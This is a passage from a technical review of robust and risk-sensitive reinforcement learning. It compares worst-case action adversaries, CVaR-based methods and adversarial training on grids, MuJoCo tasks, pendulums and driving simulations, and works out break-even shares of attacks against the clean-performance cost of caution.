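The settings probably explain part of the difference. For the older models, Nie and colleagues used the values recommended in 2019, which came from tuning on Hopper. Those models also came closest to TD3 on Hopper, reaching 91% of its clean return. For their own method, Nie and colleagues adjusted the shift limit and the weighting of the critics to each task. A fairer comparison would give every method the same amount of tuning.

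A stronger baseline may explain another part. Tessler and colleagues compared their models with DDPG, which doesn't guard against overestimating the value of actions. TD3 does, and it also adds a little random noise to the next action when computing the critic's target. If the 2019 gains came partly from regularisation, TD3 already has some of that benefit. Training TD3 with simple random noise in its actions also raised clean return by 15% over ordinary TD3 on HalfCheetah, but slightly lowered it on the other three tasks.

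The two studies also test different disturbances. The probabilistic model prepares a robot to lose control completely on some steps, but Nie and colleagues' attack shifts every action by a limited amount. This mismatch could lower the older models' scores under attack, but it can't explain their low returns without an attack. On present evidence, OA-TD3 is the better choice for small, constant shifts in the motor command, and the 2019 models need new tuning for each robot. The comparison didn't test sudden takeovers, so it doesn't show which method handles them best.

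### A formula for the worst disturbance

Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, need neither an adversary network nor a search. They assume that the designer knows the equations of motion and that a motor command $u$ enters these equations linearly:

$$\dot x = a(x) + B(x)\,(u + \xi)$$

Here $x$ is the state and $\dot x$ its rate of change, $a(x)$ is how the machine would move without its motor, $B(x)$ describes the motor's effect, and $\xi$ is the adversary's disturbance of the command. Many robots satisfy this condition, because their acceleration changes in proportion to motor torque.

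Over a very short time, the value $V$ then changes in proportion to the disturbance. A quantity that changes at a constant slope has its minimum at the edge of the permitted range, in the downhill direction. If the disturbance may have a size of at most $\alpha$, the worst one is

$$\xi^* = -\alpha\,\frac{B^\top \nabla V}{\lVert B^\top \nabla V\rVert}$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value with respect to the state, and $B^\top\nabla V$ is the slope with respect to the motor command.

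The formula is simple for a single motor. Suppose an extra volt would raise the value by 4 points per second, and the adversary can change the voltage by up to half a volt. The adversary then lowers the voltage by half a volt, which reduces the value by 2 points per second. If an extra volt would reduce the value, the adversary adds half a volt instead.

The robot's best command also has a formula. It follows the same slope uphill, and the reward's penalty on large commands determines how far. The command and the disturbance appear in separate terms, which is generally not true in the noisy model because the value can curve over its longer time step.

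Lutter and colleagues derive similar formulas for disturbances of the state, the observation and the model parameters, such as a pendulum's mass. The formulas for the observation and the model parameters also assume that the disturbance hardly changes the motor's effect. The training method, robust fitted value iteration, samples states from the whole range the machine can reach. It simulates a short motion from each state with both the controller and the adversary acting, then fits a neural network to the resulting values. The same procedure without an adversary is the expectation-based counterpart.

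### Tests on physical pendulums

Lutter and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on two laboratory machines. One is a cartpole, in which a motor-driven cart swings a pole upright and balances it. The other is a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. They trained the robust policies against all four kinds of disturbance at once, including errors of up to 15% in the model parameters, so these tests don't isolate the effect of action perturbations.

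The main competitors were PPO and SAC, a method that rewards entropy. The versions in the table used *domain randomisation*, which means that they trained on simulated pendulums with randomly varied parameters and maximised the average return. They started from pendulum angles all around the circle. The table gives success rates and average rewards on the standard machines, where a reward closer to zero is better:

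| Policy | Cartpole | Furuta pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fitted value iteration | 100%, −74 | 100%, −278 |
| Same method without an adversary | 73%, −144 | 100%, −82 |
| SAC with domain randomisation | 40%, −296 | 100%, −92 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 40%, −144 | 100%, −81 |

The robust policy performed best on the cartpole. One other version of SAC, trained from a narrower range of starting angles, also succeeded every time, but its average reward was only −395. All the physical success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per policy. In that case, ordinary fitted value iteration failed 4 times and the robust version never failed. If those four failures were distributed at random among the 30 attempts, all four would belong to the ordinary version about one time in 20, so the difference in success rates is suggestive but not conclusive.

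Changing the pendulum's mass produced a clearer difference. Lutter and colleagues attached small weights to the pendulum, or to the opposite side of its pivot to imitate a lighter one. On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy swung the pendulum up in nearly the same way with every weight. Once the added weight reached 3 grams, the ordinary version failed on several swings before balancing the pendulum. Policies trained with domain randomisation began to fail on both machines as the weight increased.

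The comparison between the two versions of fitted value iteration is the fairest, since they differ only in the adversary. However, Lutter and colleagues trained the ordinary version only on a single, fixed pendulum, not with randomly varied masses, so we can't tell how much of the benefit requires training against a worst case and how much would come from any variation in training. SAC and PPO did train with varied masses, but they learn differently and don't use the equations of motion directly.

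The robust policy resisted these changes by using more force. As soon as the pendulum left its planned path, the policy corrected it with a command close to the motor's limit. Engineers call such a policy *stiff*. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, an earlier paper on the same method, also attributes the method's robustness to stiffer control. Pessimism makes the robot on the cliff grid keep its distance from danger, but a pendulum has to pass through unstable positions to reach its goal, so a pessimistic policy prepares for a push by reacting harder to every deviation.

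Stiffness helped on the cartpole, where friction holds the cart in place until the motor pushes hard enough. The robust policy overcame the friction at once and kept the cart near the centre, while the ordinary policy waited until the pole had tipped further, and the cart moved back and forth. On the Furuta pendulum, small delays in the control loop made the strong commands arrive slightly late, so the robust policy kept overcorrecting and the arm rattled. Its average reward was −278, compared with −82 for the ordinary policy, mainly because of the penalty for large commands. During the swing-up alone, the rewards were comparable. Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimisation "a double-edged sword" because the stiffness it produces helped on one system and hurt on the other.

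### When an adversary prevents learning

These successful policies learned from states sampled across the machine's whole range. Lutter and colleagues also tested a version that learns only from the states its current policy visits, as most reinforcement learning does. With an adversary of the same strength, this version failed to learn the task on either the cartpole or the Furuta pendulum, even in simulation.

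With a stronger adversary, the version that samples every state learned more slowly and earned a slightly lower final reward, but the version that learns from its own visits often ended up with a policy that did nothing. Early in training, the adversary defeats every attempt to swing the pendulum up, and each attempt lowers the reward because large motor commands are penalised, so staying still earns more than anything else the robot has tried. The other version found a sequence of commands that succeeds despite the adversary, but this robot stops trying before it discovers one.

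On Hopper, Tessler and colleagues' adversary had the opposite effect and provided useful exploration. This may be because the two adversaries interfere differently. Tessler and colleagues' adversary takes over on one step in ten, and the actor can still discover what works because it has full control on the rest. Lutter and colleagues' adversary opposes the robot all the time. Their exploration noise also changes so rapidly that it largely averages out, so the pendulum rarely strays far from what the current policy would do. The failure on InvertedPendulum suggests that even occasional takeovers can be too much for a balancing task.

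Sampling every state avoids the problem but is feasible only for small machines. With ten sample points for each number in the state, the Furuta pendulum's two angles and two speeds need 10,000 samples, while Walker2d's 17 numbers would need $10^{17}$. A larger robot has to learn from the states it visits, so the designer must find an adversary that is strong enough to matter but still lets the robot succeed sometimes. Lutter and colleagues set the adversary's limits by hand. They propose adjusting these limits between rounds of training with data from the physical machine, and allowing stronger disturbances only in states that need robustness.

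## What pessimistic planning costs when nothing attacks

A worst-case policy is designed for interference that may never occur. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, how much loss the policy prevents when they do, and how much reward it gives up when they don't.

### The break-even share of attacks

Suppose a designer has trained an expectation-based policy and a worst-case policy for the same task. The *loss* $L$ is the amount by which the worst-case policy's clean return is lower. The *gain* $G$ is the amount by which its return is higher in runs with an attack. If attacks occur in a share $p$ of runs, choosing the worst-case policy brings in $pG$ per run on average and costs $(1-p)L$. With a positive loss and a positive gain, it pays when

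$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even share. If the worst-case policy loses nothing on clean runs, any gain under attack makes it the better choice. If it does worse on clean runs and no better under attack, it is never the better choice.

On the cliff grid, a robot that takes the second row, one above the edge, gives up 2 points when nothing attacks. Against an adversary that takes over 1% of moves, this detour saves about 8.6 points, so it breaks even if the adversary is present in 2/10.6, or 19%, of runs. Against an adversary that takes over 5% of moves, it saves about 48.6 points and breaks even at 4% of runs. In both cases, the adversary takes over about one move in 500 averaged over all runs, which is also the break-even rate if every run has the same weak adversary. The top row saves slightly more than the second row against the stronger adversary, but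 it gives up 4 points on runs without an attack, so it breaks even at 7.5% of runs.

Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the break-even share unchanged, so it can be compared across tasks with different reward scales. But a policy has a separate break-even share for each kind of attack, and a weak or badly chosen attack can make the share misleading. The formula also compares averages, so a designer who can't accept even one accident needs more than the formula to choose a policy.

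### When ending the run looks best

Too much pessimism can make a robot cause the accident it was meant to avoid. Suppose a robot is on a narrow ledge with a goal at the end. Five moves, each with a reward of −1, take it to the last cell, and a sixth reaches the goal for +10. A fall gives a reward of −12 and ends the run. The robot has no detour, and an adversary that takes control in any cell can push it off.

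The backup with adversary strength $\kappa$ gives these values for setting out along the ledge:

| κ | Value of walking | Value of jumping off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −12 |
| 0.1 | −3.1 | −12 |
| 0.2 | −8.2 | −12 |
| 0.3 | −11.1 | −12 |
| 0.4 | −12.6 | −12 |

When $\kappa$ is above about 0.35, the robot jumps, because its action values are calculated as if it will fall anyway and each step before the fall subtracts another point. With the equal mixture of best and worst actions that Gaskett tried, it would jump from any cell with four or more ordinary moves left.

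More generally, trying for the goal is better than jumping only if

$$P\,(g + F) > T$$

where $P$ is the robot's estimate of its chance of arriving, $g$ is the reward for the goal, $F$ is the penalty for a fall and $T$ is the expected number of ordinary moves at −1 each. Jumping therefore requires a hazard that ends the run and a cost for each step. On the standard cliff grid it would make no sense, because a robot that falls restarts and still has to reach the goal. If steps are free, $T$ drops out and the robot has no reason to hurry towards a fall. But it may then have no reason to move either, since standing still costs nothing.

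Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, report that some agents trained with an older risk-sensitive method, which gives disappointing surprises more weight than pleasant ones, jumped off a cliff immediately. Their grid is 4 cells by 6, with four cliff cells between the start and the goal. A fall earns −12, the goal earns +10 and other moves earn −1. Each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction, except that moves into the goal always succeed. They tried settings of the method from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 500,000 runs of training. Every resulting agent either jumped or walked along the edge as Q-learning agents do.

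If a fall ends the run and nothing is discounted, random slips on the edge route reduce the return by about 1.95 points, and the detour's two extra moves reduce it by 2. Even slight pessimism should therefore have favoured the detour. Szlak and Shamir suspect that the surprises on this grid vary too widely for a single weighting to strike the right balance. Their own method, which replays the worst remembered outcomes of actions with highly variable rewards, did find a safer route.

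Gaskett's worst-case criterion also produced a safe route on this grid, so pessimism doesn't always lead to jumping. Szlak and Shamir still describe jumping as well documented on cliff tasks and cite Gaskett's 2003 paper for it.

### A robot that never reaches the gold

Excessive caution is still a problem for newer methods. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues) lists overly conservative policies among the common faults of safe-exploration methods. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) measures how much caution reduces performance on three tasks. The adversary in that paper changes the robot's observations, not its actions, so the results apply to action perturbations only by analogy.

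The simplest task is a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Reaching the gold cell earns +10, reaching the bomb earns −10, and every other move earns −1. A run ends when the robot reaches the gold or the bomb, or after 1,000 steps. The robot always makes the move it chooses, but the attacker can misreport the robot's position as a neighbouring cell.

The method under test comes from earlier work by Sun and Zheng. The robot keeps a list of the cells it could be in, given its past observations and actions. For each action, it finds the lowest value across these cells, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. It uses this worst-case rule both in the backup during training and when choosing actions afterwards. A *greedy* robot treats the reported position as correct and picks the action with the highest value there.

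To separate the two uses, Venkatesh and colleagues also trained robots with the ordinary Q-learning backup, using data collected under attack while actions were chosen by the worst-case rule. They then tested the values from each kind of training with each way of choosing actions. The table gives averages over 500 separately trained robots. The attackers are neural networks trained against the same decision rule they are tested on, and those facing the worst-case rule also receive the robot's list of cells.

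| Training | Choice in the test | Clean return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | greedy | 7.35 | −612 |
| Pessimistic backup | worst-case | −687 | −435 |
| Pessimistic backup | greedy | −15 | −690 |
| Ordinary backup, attacked | greedy | 7.45 | −564 |
| Ordinary backup, attacked | worst-case | −732 | −611 |

The full worst-case method lost about 695 points on clean runs and gained 177 under attack. Attacks would therefore have to occur in 80% of runs for it to break even.

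Stalled runs explain almost all of the loss. In a log of 50 robots, 69.7% of the clean runs lasted until the 1,000-step limit, for a return of −1,000 each. Walking straight into the bomb would have lost the robot at most 16 points from anywhere on the grid. Avoiding it led to a much larger loss, which built up through small penalties at each step.

The learned values were mostly sound. Robots that acted greedily on them had a median clean return of 7.09, almost as good as ordinary Q-learning's. Their mean was −15 because a few robots did very badly. Of the 695 points lost, about 97% came from applying the worst-case rule during the test and 3% from pessimistic training.

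A small example shows how a worst-case rule can stall. A robot in a corridor knows that it is next to the gold, but not on which side. Moving toward the gold earns 10, while moving the wrong way means coming back, for a total of 8. Bumping into the wall loses 1 point, but the robot could still collect the gold afterward, so this is worth 9 whichever side the gold is on. The worst-case rule therefore picks the wall, because either move could earn only 8. The bump doesn't reveal where the gold is, so the robot keeps bumping into the wall until the run stops.

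The value of 9 is wrong because it is calculated as if the robot will know its position after the bump. A pessimistic backup would lower the value of the bump to 7, and the robot would then move. In the experiment, however, the pessimistic backup only reduced the share of clean runs that stalled from 73.5% to 69.7%. Venkatesh and colleagues note that the values need not converge when this kind of backup is repeated, unlike with the discounted backup for an action adversary.

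### Which attacks the robot faces

The 80% break-even share depends on how strong the attackers are. Against attackers that couldn't see the robot's list of possible cells, the worst-case method's return was −159, which would put the break-even share at about 61%. When the attackers could see the list, the return fell to −435. Testing only against the weaker attackers would have made the method look much more useful than it was.

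The worst-case robot did better under attack than on clean runs, even against the stronger attackers, because false reports helped it rule out more cells. Its list of possible cells averaged 2.5 under attack and 3.6 on clean runs. An attacker could have done more damage by reporting the true position every time and letting the robot stall. To allow for this, Venkatesh and colleagues also took each robot's lowest return across 21 attackers and the clean test. By that measure, the worst-case method averaged −744 and ordinary Q-learning −969, which gives a break-even share of 76%.

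From this lowest return, they conclude that most of the protection comes from using the worst-case rule in the test. With values from the pessimistic backup, that rule beat the greedy one for 89.6% of robots. The worst-case rule therefore causes the loss but also provides most of the protection, so a designer can't remove it without giving up that protection. The results against matched attackers are less clear. The rule helped only when the robot had also trained pessimistically. With values from the ordinary backup, it scored −611, while the greedy rule scored −564.

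### Why the cost nearly disappears on a finer map

Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the test on a continuous version of the grid, where the robot moves half a unit at a time and a neural network replaces the table. This map has a second bomb next to the gold and a barrier with a gap. The attacker can shift each coordinate of the reported position by up to 0.25. A run stops after 100 steps.

Here the return without an attack fell only from 4.08 to 3.67, a loss of 0.41. Against an attacker that searched for the most harmful observation, it rose from −20.75 to 1.98, a gain of 22.73. The pessimistic method therefore breaks even if about 2% of episodes are attacked. The loss is uncertain because results varied by more than 0.41 among the ten trained robots, but even a loss of 2 points would raise the break-even share to only 8%.

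The gain depended on an attacker that targeted the robot's decision rule. With random sensor errors of the same maximum size, the two policies scored 4.34 and 4.37, which is no real difference. Under a standard gradient attack, they scored 4.06 and 4.02. A designer worried about ordinary sensor noise would have little reason to accept even the small loss in performance when there is no attack.

The most likely reason for the gap between 80% and 2% is the size of the uncertainty relative to the map. On the 5 by 5 grid, a reported position is consistent with up to five cells, a fifth of the map, and the error can be as large as a whole move. On the continuous map, the possible positions cover at most 1% of the area, and the error along each axis is at most half a move. When the possible positions cover a fifth of the map, each useful action will often be bad from at least one of them.

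The different step limits probably matter less. A limit of 1,000 makes the penalty for stalling look ten times as large as a limit of 100 does, but it has a similar effect on both sides of the calculation. Attackers on the small grid must also have relied mainly on trapping the robot in loops, since hitting the bomb loses only 10 points.

Venkatesh and colleagues offer the same explanation but say they haven't tested it on a larger grid. A shorter experiment on the continuous map, with three robots per setting, provides some support. Clean return under the worst-case rule was about −3 at a maximum shift of 0.25, close to zero at 0.3 and about −5 at 0.35. It then fell to −21 at 0.4 and was −11 at 0.5. The trend is uneven, but large shifts reduced the return much more than small ones.

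This experiment also suggests that the 2% is a favourable result. At a shift of 0.25, the shorter experiment had a clean loss of more than 7 points, which the final training schedule mostly removed. Venkatesh and colleagues chose 0.25 for the final test because the greedy reading of the values degraded least at that shift. They didn't repeat the final test at larger shifts, where the loss might have been greater.

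The worst-case method had no clean loss on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. All five of its robots reached the maximum score of 500, as did the ordinary ones. With random sensor errors, the worst-case method averaged 484 and the ordinary one 291. The break-even share is therefore zero, although the cap on the score could hide small differences. The training program also kept the version of each robot with the best clean score, which protected against a clean loss.

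The robot's list of possible states has to be accurate as well as short. The successful CartPole version calculated the possible states from the exact equations of motion. An earlier version estimated them with a neural network, and its score without attacks fell from 499 to 132. Under a matched attack it scored 11, compared with 113 for the ordinary robot, so it was worse both with and without attacks and would be the worse choice however often attacks occurred.

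### Caution on a physical robot

Losses of this kind also appear outside reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person. Its networks learned from labelled examples, and the perturbations affected its sensor readings rather than its actions, so this is again only an analogy.

Lechner and colleagues trained a network to drive a robot using laser distance readings, and never to drive it forward when the readings showed an obstacle within 20 cm. At the mildest safety level, this rule applied only if at least three neighbouring rays detected the obstacle. The next level required just one ray, and the strictest level covered a wider range of readings from the other rays. The researchers then tested the robot in seven situations without any attack.

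The network with ordinary training handled all seven. The networks trained for safety handled five at the mildest level, four at the next and none at the strictest. At the mildest level, the robot failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. At the next level, it also failed to pass through a gate. All three require driving close to obstacles, and the networks at these two levels made errors only while moving forward. As on the grids, caution reduced performance most where the task required the robot to go near a hazard.

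But Lechner and colleagues found laser readings that made the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it, which the safety-trained networks would never do. They didn't run the seven situations under attack, so we can only estimate the break-even share. If an attack always made the ordinary robot fail and never affected the others, the share would be 2/7, or 29%, at the mildest level and 43% at the next. No share would be enough at the strictest level, because that robot never completes the task. In this calculation, a collision is no worse than failing to get through a gate. A designer who considers a collision much worse would accept the safer network at a lower share.

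A second network recognised hand gestures from camera images. Lechner and colleagues trained it on images altered to cause as many errors as possible, a method called adversarial training. When the alterations during training changed each pixel by at most 1 step on a scale of 256, the robot misread two gestures in the seven situations, the same number as with ordinary training. At 2 steps, it misread 18. People can't see even 2-step alterations, but training against them apparently already meant covering a large set of possible images.

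### Clean gains and the choice of comparison

In MuJoCo, several worst-case methods have achieved higher returns than ordinary training without attacks. If such a policy also does better under attack, it is the right choice by the formula even if attacks never happen. These gains aren't reliable, though. The probabilistic method did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, and the stiff worst-case controller rattled on the physical Furuta pendulum. The gains also depend on which ordinary policy they are measured against.

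Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether larger networks, newer designs and better training methods had eliminated the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. For gesture recognition, a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, identified 85.9% of new images correctly after ordinary training and 89.9% after mild adversarial training. Compared only with ordinary training of the same network, adversarial training seems to improve accuracy.

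However, a much smaller transformer reached 94.1% with ordinary training. A designer who cares only about clean accuracy would choose that one, and the robust network is still about 4 points less accurate. The large transformer probably had too few images to learn from, and adversarial training made up for part of that. Worst-case training may have helped some MuJoCo policies for a similar reason. A fair measure of the lost performance compares the worst-case policy with the best ordinary policy the designer could have trained.

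Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the improvement in robustness by an order of magnitude, but their gesture results look better for robustness if attacks are at all common. The most robust transformer identified 88.9% of new images. On a separate set, it withstood attacks on 89.7% of images, compared with 0.8% for the small ordinary transformer. Losing 5.2 points of clean accuracy to gain 88.9 points of robustness breaks even when about 6% of images are attacked. The trade is probably not worthwhile for most robots, because their cameras will never face that many attacks.

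The driving results are less favourable to adversarial training, which prepares a network for the worst small change to each pixel. Most networks with ordinary training steered a simulated car through 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but no network trained against the larger pixel changes could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the cars crash more often in autumn and at night, conditions that were missing from the training data.

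### The whole curve between two policies

A designer doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, score each policy by a weighted sum:

$$\lambda \times \text{nominal return} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{worst-case return}$$

The nominal return is the average return under the designer's best guess of the model. If that guess describes clean runs and the worst case describes attacked ones, $1-\lambda$ is the share of attacked runs. Someone who knows this share can look for the best policy at that weight directly.

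Most designers don't know how much weight to give the worst case, so Xu and Mannor compute the best policies for every weight. Their method applies when the rewards are uncertain but the transition probabilities are known. It finds the best policy at one end of the range of weights, changes the weight until a different policy becomes optimal, and repeats this across the range. The resulting curve shows how much nominal return is lost for each improvement in the worst case.

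In one example, a machine costs more to run as it gets older. At each stage, the owner can replace it at a known price or keep running it at an uncertain cost, and the uncertainty also grows with age. The policy with the lowest expected cost averages 16.79, but its cost can reach 29.28 in the worst case. The most cautious policy averages 18.76 and limits the worst case to 25.68. The cautious owner therefore pays 1.97 more in the nominal case and saves 3.60 in the worst case, so the two policies break even if the worst case occurs 35% of the time. Near that share, a moderately cautious policy can do better than either.

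The problem becomes harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain, as they are when an adversary takes over some of a robot's actions. Xu and Mannor show with a small example that the best policy may then depend on how the agent reached a state. In one state, the agent can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. One path leads to this state under both models, and with the two models weighted equally, the gamble is better there, with a total of 12 against 10. An agent that arrives by a path that leads there only in the worst case should take the certain 5, because the gamble would give 4.

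The same reasoning applies when only some runs have an attacker. A robot that has just moved in a direction it didn't choose has evidence that this is one of the attacked runs, so it should keep further from the cliff than a robot in the same cell that has always moved as it chose. The break-even share compares policies that ignore this evidence. A policy that used it could stay close to the short route on runs without an attacker and become cautious after the first takeover, although Xu and Mannor warn that finding the best policy with memory may be intractable.

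## Settings between the average and the worst case

Xu and Mannor's curve covers every degree of caution, but a designer still has to choose one. For interference with actions, the designer can set the adversary strength $\kappa$. The main alternative is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst return that can occur.

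### Two routes with ten returns each

Suppose a robot has crossed a slippery floor ten times by each of two routes. It fell once on the short route, and that crossing had a return of −40. It never fell on the detour, which was slower.

| Route | Ten returns, worst first | Mean | Worst half | Worst fifth | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −40, −10, −10, −10, −10, −10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | −13 | −16 | −25 | −40 |
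| Detour | −17, −15, −14, −14, −14, −14, −14, −14, −14, −14 | −14.4 | −14.8 | −16 | −17 |

The last four columns give CVaR at $\alpha$ = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The short route is 1.4 points better on average but 23 points worse in the worst tenth of outcomes. The ranking changes at $\alpha = 0.65$, below which the detour scores higher.

A very small $\alpha$ can hide differences in risk. If the robot had fallen on five of its ten short crossings, the worst tenth of returns would still average −40. When $\alpha$ is smaller than the accident rate, CVaR depends only on how bad the accidents are, not on how often they happen.

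### A share of runs or a probability per move

The adversary strength $\kappa$ is a probability per move, so its effect grows with the length of the task. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the robot loses control on average about 1.5 times in a 15-move crossing and 100 times in a 1,000-move run. CVaR applies to whole runs, however long they are. A designer with a record of motor faults can use it to estimate $\kappa$, while one who cares about the worst 1% of trips can set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

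CVaR also guards only against the kinds of bad luck present in training. The standard cliff grid has no randomness, so a robot that always follows the edge route earns −13 every time. Its CVaR is therefore −13 at every $\alpha$, and even the most cautious setting leaves it at the edge. An action adversary with a $\kappa$ above about 0.002 moves the robot away from the edge, because the designer has specified takeovers as a possible fault and the backup includes them, although none occurred in training.

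### CVaR as an adversary with a budget

CVaR can also be read as a worst case. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it equals the average result under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. These errors can multiply the probability of each outcome by at most $\eta$, and the probabilities must still add up to 1, so an outcome with zero probability stays impossible.

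In the example, each return on the short route has a probability of 0.1. An adversary with $\eta = 2$ does the most harm by raising the probabilities of the five worst returns to 0.2 each and lowering the other five to zero. The average is then −16, which is the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\eta = 10$, the adversary can make the fall certain, and the average is −40. In general, the worst average an adversary can produce is the CVaR at $\alpha = 1/\eta$.

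In a task with many steps, the adversary applies a factor $\delta_t$ to each transition, and the budget limits their product along the path:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \eta = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Suppose one move in ten goes in a random direction, so the chance of slipping towards the hazard is 2.5%. An adversary with a budget of 25 can raise this chance tenfold, to 25%. If the robot then slips, the adversary has a budget of 2.5 left for the rest of the run. If it doesn't slip, the budget rises to 32.5, because the adversary had made that outcome less likely.

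The budget limits long sequences of bad luck more than $\kappa$ does. Two slips in a row towards the hazard have a natural probability of 1 in 1,600, which a budget of 100 can raise to 1 in 16. An action adversary with $\kappa = 0.1$ takes over twice in a row with a probability of only 1 in 100. For four in a row, the budget is stricter, with a probability of 1 in 25,600 compared with 1 in 10,000 for the action adversary.

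In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) consider a budget for the whole run more plausible than a limit on each step. With a per-step limit, they argue, the adversary may use its full strength every time, so a high limit makes the policy too cautious and a low one gives little protection. A whole-run budget seems right for bad luck, but a real attacker who can strike again at any moment has no such budget.

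In a grid test by Chow and colleagues, the policy with the lowest average cost failed more than 120 times in 400 runs on altered maps. The policy for $\alpha = 0.11$, a budget of about 9, failed 5 times. Its successful runs had an average cost of 18.878, about 4% more than the other policy's 18.137.

Finding the best policy for CVaR is harder than evaluating a given one, because the best action can depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, a robot that has just slipped badly is probably already in one of its worst runs, so it should now maximise its average return over the rest of the run. But if the robot may be under attack, it should become more cautious after a first takeover.

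Chow and colleagues proposed a step-by-step calculation for finding the policy, but it can misestimate CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the calculation estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that such errors have no upper limit. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) presents a task in which no single policy is optimal for every starting $\alpha$.

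### Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 beside lava

Godbout and colleagues built a training method, ACReL, on the budgeted adversary. One neural network controls the robot and another learns how to use the adversary's budget. They prove that the robot's policy is optimal for CVaR at $\alpha = 1/\eta$ if the two networks reach the equilibrium of their game, where neither can improve by changing its policy alone. The proof that training reaches this equilibrium assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, an assumption that neural networks and real tasks generally don't satisfy.

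Their test grid has a patch of lava near both the start and the goal. Each step costs 0.035, the goal earns 1 and stepping into the lava costs 1. A run ends at the goal, in the lava or after 40 steps, and 10% of moves are random. Godbout and colleagues trained ten robots at each of three budgets, for up to 5 million steps each:

| Budget η | CVaR level α | Learned route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | slightly further from the lava than the reference route |
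| 25 | 0.04 | close to the reference route |
| 100 | 0.01 | slightly further from the lava than the reference route |

The reference routes run farther from the lava as the budget grows. Godbout and colleagues computed them with Chow and colleagues' method, so the routes may not be exactly optimal. IQN-CVaR, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of using an adversary, was also slightly overcautious at budgets of 1 and 100. At a budget of 25, it was further from the reference than ACReL was.

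The extra caution at a budget of 1 probably comes from the robot's own exploration, which also keeps SARSA away from the cliff. It can't come from the adversary, because every factor must equal 1 at that budget, so the adversary can't change anything.

The trained adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the robot was close to the lava. With larger budgets, it also learned to make random moves rarer than their natural rate of 10% in the open middle of the grid, which built up budget for the approach to the goal.

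Some runs of both methods ended with poor policies even after 5 million steps. The robot observes only its own position, so it has to find the goal by chance the first time. Godbout and colleagues think unlucky robots rarely received the reward for the goal and learned only to stay out of the lava. Staying out for all 40 steps loses 1.4 points, more than stepping into the lava does. Unless later penalties are heavily discounted, no choice of $\alpha$ makes this the best policy, so these runs failed because the robots didn't learn well, not because they were too pessimistic.

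*Return Capping* (2025) describes a maze in which a guard on the shortest path sometimes imposes a large penalty. The policy with the highest CVaR takes a longer path around the guard. In one version, a robot that never reaches the goal has a higher CVaR than one that takes the guarded path, so optimizing CVaR favors not reaching the goal until the learner discovers the longer path.

### One driving policy with adjustable caution

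A designer may not want to fix $\alpha$ before training. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a single network that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the same policy can drive cautiously or boldly. They drew a new $\alpha$ at random for each training run. The critic estimates the mean and spread of future returns, and the actor learns to raise the CVaR computed from those estimates.

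The network controlled a simulated car's acceleration in two manoeuvres, a left turn across traffic and a merge onto a highway. Other drivers might yield, ignore the car or speed up. The penalty for a collision was 50 points, a completed manoeuvre earned 10 to 60 points depending on its speed, and failing to complete it earned nothing. Tang and colleagues first tried a much larger collision penalty, for example 1,000 points, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

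They then tested the policies in faster and denser traffic than in training. In the left turn, settings of 0.02 and 0.1 gave no collisions and completed every turn, while a setting of 1 led to collisions in 15% to 26% of runs. The merge was less favourable to caution. The table averages six altered traffic conditions with 100 runs each, and includes DDPG, which maximises the average return:

| Policy | Collisions | Completed merges |
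|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0.2% | 4% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0.3% | 50% |
| α = 0.6 | 1.5% | 84% |
| α = 1 | 12% | 84% |
| DDPG | 4% | 96% |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 avoided about 11 collisions per 100 attempts with almost no drawback. Lowering it again to 0.3 avoided one more collision but gave up 34 merges, and below 0.3 the car mostly waited. Waiting earns no reward but carries little risk, so a sufficiently cautious policy waits when traffic leaves no comfortable gap.

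The best setting also differed between manoeuvres in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. In the left turn, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the collision rate from 0% to 24%. In the merge, the same change increased the collision rate only from 2% to 4%, and completed merges rose from 83% to 89%.

The $\alpha$ values in this study may not be true CVaR levels. For returns that follow a bell curve, CVaR is the mean minus a number of standard deviations. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, give the standard formula for that number:

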